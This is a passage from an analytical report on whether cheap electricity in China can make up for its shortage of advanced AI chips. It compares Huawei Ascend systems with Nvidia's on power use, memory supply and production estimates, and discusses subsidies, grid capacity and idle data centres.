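Harici's version is better because it gives the measure the sources were comparing, electricity used for the same number of tokens, whereas "less efficient" is often used loosely for either meaning. A typical domestic chip would then use about 40 per cent more electricity than an H20. With electricity at half price, it would cost 30 per cent less to power than an H20 at full price, and the advantage would disappear only if it used twice as much electricity.

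Some data centres probably did not receive the full discount. Harici reports that the subsidies would bring the price down to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. If that was half the previous price, data centres had been paying 0.8 yuan, but Caixin's *Expert calls for electricity computing integration to build China's AI edge* (2026) puts Chinese prices at 0.3 to 0.7 yuan. A cut from 0.57 to 0.4 yuan, or 30 per cent, would fit that range better. With that cut, the electricity bill for a chip that uses 40 per cent more power than an H20 would be just 2 per cent lower than the H20's bill at the unsubsidised price, so the subsidy would do little more than offset the extra electricity use.

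The electricity used to generate each token costs little. Hu Rong, of a power grid research institute, told Caixin that generating a million tokens takes 0.1 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours. At Caixin's prices that costs between 0.03 and 0.21 yuan, so halving the price saves about a tenth of a yuan at most. Some local governments also offered cash. One of the newspaper's sources said that certain incentives were enough to cover about a year of a data centre's operating costs, which could matter more to a company choosing a site.

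Inner Mongolia's published policy confirms the low prices but not the condition about chips. The regional government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) promises data centres in its main cluster stable, low-cost power, at least 80 per cent of it green. None of its five clauses on electricity mentions where the chips come from. It was issued more than a year before Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia, so the condition may have been added later. It also tells officials to steer large projects to the cluster through "window guidance", the Chinese term for informal instructions to companies. Officials could impose a rule about chips the same way, without publishing it.

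It is unclear whether the discounts lasted through 2026. In September China Daily reported that green power in Inner Mongolia cost about 0.35 yuan, slightly less than the subsidised price a year earlier, but did not mention subsidies or chips. If every data centre can now get that price, the incentive to use domestic chips has weakened. Inner Mongolia has ended support abruptly before, when it withdrew earlier electricity subsidies in 2022 to comply with central government directives, according to Caixin's *Chinese tech giants struggle to power AI data center boom* (2025).

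### A national network that needs domestic chips

The government's largest reported plan combines power and chips. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. According to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), the National Development and Reform Commission would link the country's scattered data centres by 2028, and state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology, including AI chips.

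The budget would average 400 billion yuan a year, somewhat more than Tencent would spend in a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg attributes the budget and the 80 per cent requirement to unnamed sources, but the network itself is official policy. An earlier government plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aimed to connect most of China's public computing capacity by 2028, including machines with different kinds of chips. A National Data Administration official said in January 2024 that the purpose was to let operators move work between regions and use the whole country's capacity as one pool. Pooling would help when chips are scarce, particularly if utilisation is below 30 per cent, as Caixin suggests.

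The government can order more power lines and pay for more buildings, but the network is also required to use 80 per cent domestic technology, so it depends on how many chips Huawei and its competitors can produce. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that limited production could delay the network beyond 2028.

China's leaders have acknowledged the weakness. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China should concentrate on mastering core technologies such as high-end chips and basic software. The 2021 plan for the East Data West Computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, had already made independent innovation a basic principle and called for breakthroughs in "key core technologies" as soon as possible, with support for both hardware and software.

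The electricity subsidies serve the same goal. MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a commentary from a German institute that studies China, describes them as part of a systematic effort to make companies "use domestic" while Chinese chips are still worse and scarcer than Western ones. Cheap power makes the weaker chips less expensive to run, which gives Huawei and Cambricon more customers and more money to improve the next generation. That officials are pushing so hard for better chips suggests they don't think electricity can replace them.

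## How far cheap electricity can make up for scarce chips

### Running more chips when each is weaker

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses extra electricity to make up for weaker chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910C chips, that work as one computer. One layer of switches connects the chips within a server and another connects the servers, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on software that moves data between the chips. Because the system fills 16 racks and copper cables work only over short distances, Huawei used nearly 7,000 optical transceivers, which send data as light and add to the system's power use.

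Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Each does about three times as much calculation as a 910C, but Huawei's CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips, so it is 1.7 times as fast overall. It also draws 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much per unit of compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which uses figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's own article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives slightly higher ratios of 4.1 and 2.5, and calls the extra power "relevant but not a limiting factor in China".

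Huawei's newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, does worse on 16-bit calculation. Huawei lists about 100 kilowatts of power for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips, the version of the 950 meant for training and generating tokens.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950, one compute cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 64 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | about 100 kW |
| 16-bit operations per second | 180 × 10¹⁵ | 300 × 10¹⁵ | 31 × 10¹⁵ |
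| Watts per trillion operations per second | 0.81 | 1.87 | 3.2 |
| Watts per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth | 252 | 455 | 391 |

The Atlas figures exclude the cabinets that hold network switches, one for every four compute cabinets, and 100 kilowatts may be the maximum rather than typical power use. Epoch AI, a research institute, thinks Huawei made the 950's processor dies smaller so that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could produce more usable ones. Taiwan's TSMC reportedly made many of the dies in the 910C. But the 950DT can do 8-bit calculations, which the 910C does not natively support, at about 1.7 watts per trillion operations per second. Nvidia's chips also run faster at 8 bits, so this does not close the gap with Nvidia.

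The gap is smaller for memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates tokens, so extra electricity makes up for weaker chips more easily in inference than in training. That fits Tencent's view that domestic chips are good enough for inference.

China as a whole can easily supply electricity on this scale. At Huawei's figure of 1.56 kilowatts per chip, the 200,000 Ascend 950s that Liang Wenfeng wanted for a very large model would draw about 313 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads would raise that to 390 megawatts if the data centre met the government's target of drawing 1.25 times as much power as its computing equipment. Running all year, the cluster would use 3.4 billion kilowatt-hours, 0.03 per cent of what China generated in 2025. If each network cabinet drew as much power as a compute cabinet, the share would be 0.04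 per cent.

The electricity is also cheap compared with the chips. With cooling, one 950DT uses about 17,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs 6,000 yuan at Inner Mongolia's price of 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. A 20 per cent rise is about 42,000 yuan, as much as seven years of electricity. Liang would write off the card over three years, and free electricity for that period would save only 7 per cent of the card's price.

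More power cannot replace chips. Huawei would need about 231 Ascend 910Cs to match the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack, so this approach uses about three times as many scarce chips. Large clusters also lose time to communication between chips, which Huawei says takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in 100,000-chip clusters built from ordinary servers, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). In Huawei's simulations, the cluster achieved 2.75 times as much of its theoretical speed when it was built from blocks of about 4,000 closely linked chips.

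Simulations cannot show how the hardware and software will behave in a months-long run. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. A completed run of a very large model on Ascend 950s would be much better evidence than a simulation, if Huawei or its customer published the number of chips, the training time and the metered electricity.

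### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4 per cent as much compute, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s against 23 million. If each Ascend drew as much power as a 950DT, running and cooling all 1.5 million would take about 0.24 per cent of China's electricity.

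The institute based its estimate on the supply of memory. AI chips for training need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor, and the US tightened controls on exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production by the memory each chip uses:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. They are designed for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.
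- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the controls or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs use HBM smuggled in 2026.

Liang's 200,000-chip cluster would therefore need almost two-thirds of the 950DTs that Huawei makes in a year.

Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would devote 30,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, rising to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allowed for defective memory and a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and assumed that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM would fall from 75 to 65 per cent. A smaller company, XMC, would add a tenth as much. Epoch AI then compared the result with Nvidia's share of world supply.

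| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The total is roughly the product of the other two rows. China's memory supply would improve greatly by 2028, but Nvidia's processors would improve faster than Huawei's, which would cancel much of the benefit. With Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

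Several of the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls that estimate highly speculative. Nvidia has not settled how much memory its main 2028 chip will have. The comparison also covers only Huawei, which Epoch AI credits with about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute production. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the gap for chips made with Chinese HBM stays above twentyfold.

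Patel, Kourabi and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025). They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and thought Huawei could not make a million chips without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because of the 950PR, which does not use HBM, and the remaining stock of foreign memory. The two forecasts are close on Chinese HBM, but both rely on SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT, so they are not independent.

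SemiAnalysis also argued that memory was a tighter limit than processors. It estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processor dies available. It noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but had not asked for more access to TSMC or to the machines that print processors.

News from the second half of 2026 suggests that Chinese production of HBM is growing slowly. In August The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making an advanced type, HBM3E, in small quantities. In October Reuters' sources said that only 20 to 30 per cent of it was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix (Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Reaching 70 per cent would roughly triple CXMT's usable output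 from the same wafers. On 25 November Downing wrote that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that the source of the HBM in Huawei's products was unknown (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026.

Huawei's own plans are more ambitious. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (September 2025), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised a new Ascend generation every year with twice the compute of the last. He also conceded that mainland China would trail in chip manufacturing processes for "a relatively long time". A year later Huawei brought forward the 960DT, the training version of its next chip, by three quarters to early 2027. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that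 a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s will have up to a petabyte of high-bandwidth memory.

That is about 250 gigabytes per chip, compared with 96 in Huawei's current 950DT cabinet, so each 960 would need about two and a half times as much memory for roughly twice the compute. As long as HBM limits production, launching the 960 early gives customers a better chip but does not increase the total compute Huawei can make.

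Huawei's roadmap gives dates and speeds for its chips but not the quantities, which are in dispute. Xu told reporters in September 2026 that the supply of 950PRs was not very large, according to iFeng Finance's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, called this "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up". Sales figures for the 950DT in 2027 would test Epoch AI's forecast, especially if an independent laboratory took some of the chips apart and identified who made the memory.

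### Getting power to the right places

Official forecasts of data centres' electricity use have risen quickly. In April 2025 Yuan reported a government forecast of 400 billion kilowatt-hours for 2030, half the current official projection. Yuan also reported a Goldman Sachs estimate of almost 600 billion. Recent use is uncertain too, because the International Energy Agency estimated 100 billion for 2024, compared with the 170 billion reported for 2025.

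Electricity would matter more if China solved its chip shortage. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. If they were as efficient as the Atlas 950 at 8-bit calculation, 18 million would use about 660 billion kilowatt-hours a year, including cooling. That is slightly more than the entire increase that officials expect between 2025 and 2030. Newer chips should need less electricity for the same work, but power could eventually become a serious constraint for a country with plenty of inefficient chips.

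For now the harder problem is distance. According to the International Energy Agency, most data centres are still in the east, far from the main wind and solar farms. The government moves electricity as well as data centres. Li reports that by July 2026 China had 43 ultra-high-voltage power lines and more than 380 gigawatts of transmission capacity between regions. That capacity is nearly a thousand times what the 200,000-chip cluster would draw, although factories and homes need the lines too. Large clusters can also be built outside the far west. Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, opened one with 100,000 domestic chips in the central city of Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026.

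Power affects how large a single cluster can be. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design unit, told reporters in September 2026 that Huawei had chosen a size of roughly 200,000 chips partly with power in mind. He called that number relatively conservative given the power delivery systems of a single region and a single data centre campus. His answer suggests that Chinese sites can power a cluster this large, but a company planning a much larger one would have to choose its site more carefully.

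Clean power is harder to arrange than power in general. Yuan notes that provinces struggle to trade it because output varies and long-distance transmission is expensive. The rules for new data centres require them to get 80 per cent of their electricity from renewables. To meet that requirement, the 200,000-chip cluster would need about 2,100 megawatts of wind and solar capacity, assuming average output is 15 per cent of capacity. This is 0.2 per cent of the renewables China plans to add by 2030, but it is a large project for one site.

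Cooling is another local limit. A system that needs 2.3 times as much power for the same work also gives off 2.3 times as much heat. Many data centres use water to remove it, and much of northern and western China is dry. Yuan reports that Beijing, Ningxia and Gansu require data centres to use water more efficiently and are phasing out those that waste power or water. The government wants more data centres in several places, including Ningxia and Gansu.

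Scarce energy in the east was one reason for East Data West Computing, and the H200s stored in Hong Kong show how serious a local shortage can be. National electricity totals cannot show how common such shortages are. Better evidence would be how long data centres in each province wait for a grid connection and how many projects officials refuse because of energy quotas or efficiency limits.

### Why data centres stand idle during a shortage

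Companies short of compute can't simply rent whatever is idle, because compute isn't interchangeable. In July 2026, Amanda Liang reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that advanced compute was scarce while some less advanced capacity was underused. She blamed incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between data centre owners and potential customers.

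Caixin's utilisation figure of below 30 per cent could refer to the share of racks filled with servers, the share of servers rented, or the share of time the chips spend computing. A data centre can fill all its racks with servers that nobody has rented, and a customer can rent every server but leave the chips waiting for data much of the time. The government's target of filling 60 per cent of racks covers only the first measure. Unless it is clear which measure Caixin's figure uses, it cannot show how much useful compute China could gain.

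Some idle chips cannot easily do the work that customers want. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter. Eight Nvidia H200s have just enough to hold it, but eight of Huawei's older Ascend 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes each, have about half that much. Their owner would have to split the model across servers linked by a fast network, which many older data centres may not have.

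Software can make as much difference. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. The leading AI companies have worked on Nvidia's software for years, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. An owner of idle Ascend chips could gain more from better software than from a lower electricity price, although engineers who can write such software are also in demand.

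Demand for the best chips comes from a few companies that want very large clusters. Liao expects six or seven leading Chinese AI labs to be training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. If each wanted 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million, about four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Scattered data centres with a thousand chips each cannot make up that shortfall, although the national network the government is building could make better use of them for inference.

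Cheap electricity helps most with these older chips. Their owners have already paid for them, so a chip is worth running as long as its tokens sell for more than the cost of electricity, upkeep and staff. Lower power prices let an inefficient chip stay in service longer. Doubling the time that underused chips spend on useful work would also double their output, and China can supply the extra electricity.

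The price of renting advanced chips would show whether this eases the shortage. If the network filled older data centres with inference and the price then fell, the idle capacity would have substituted for advanced chips. If the price stayed high, AI labs would still be short of chips for training.
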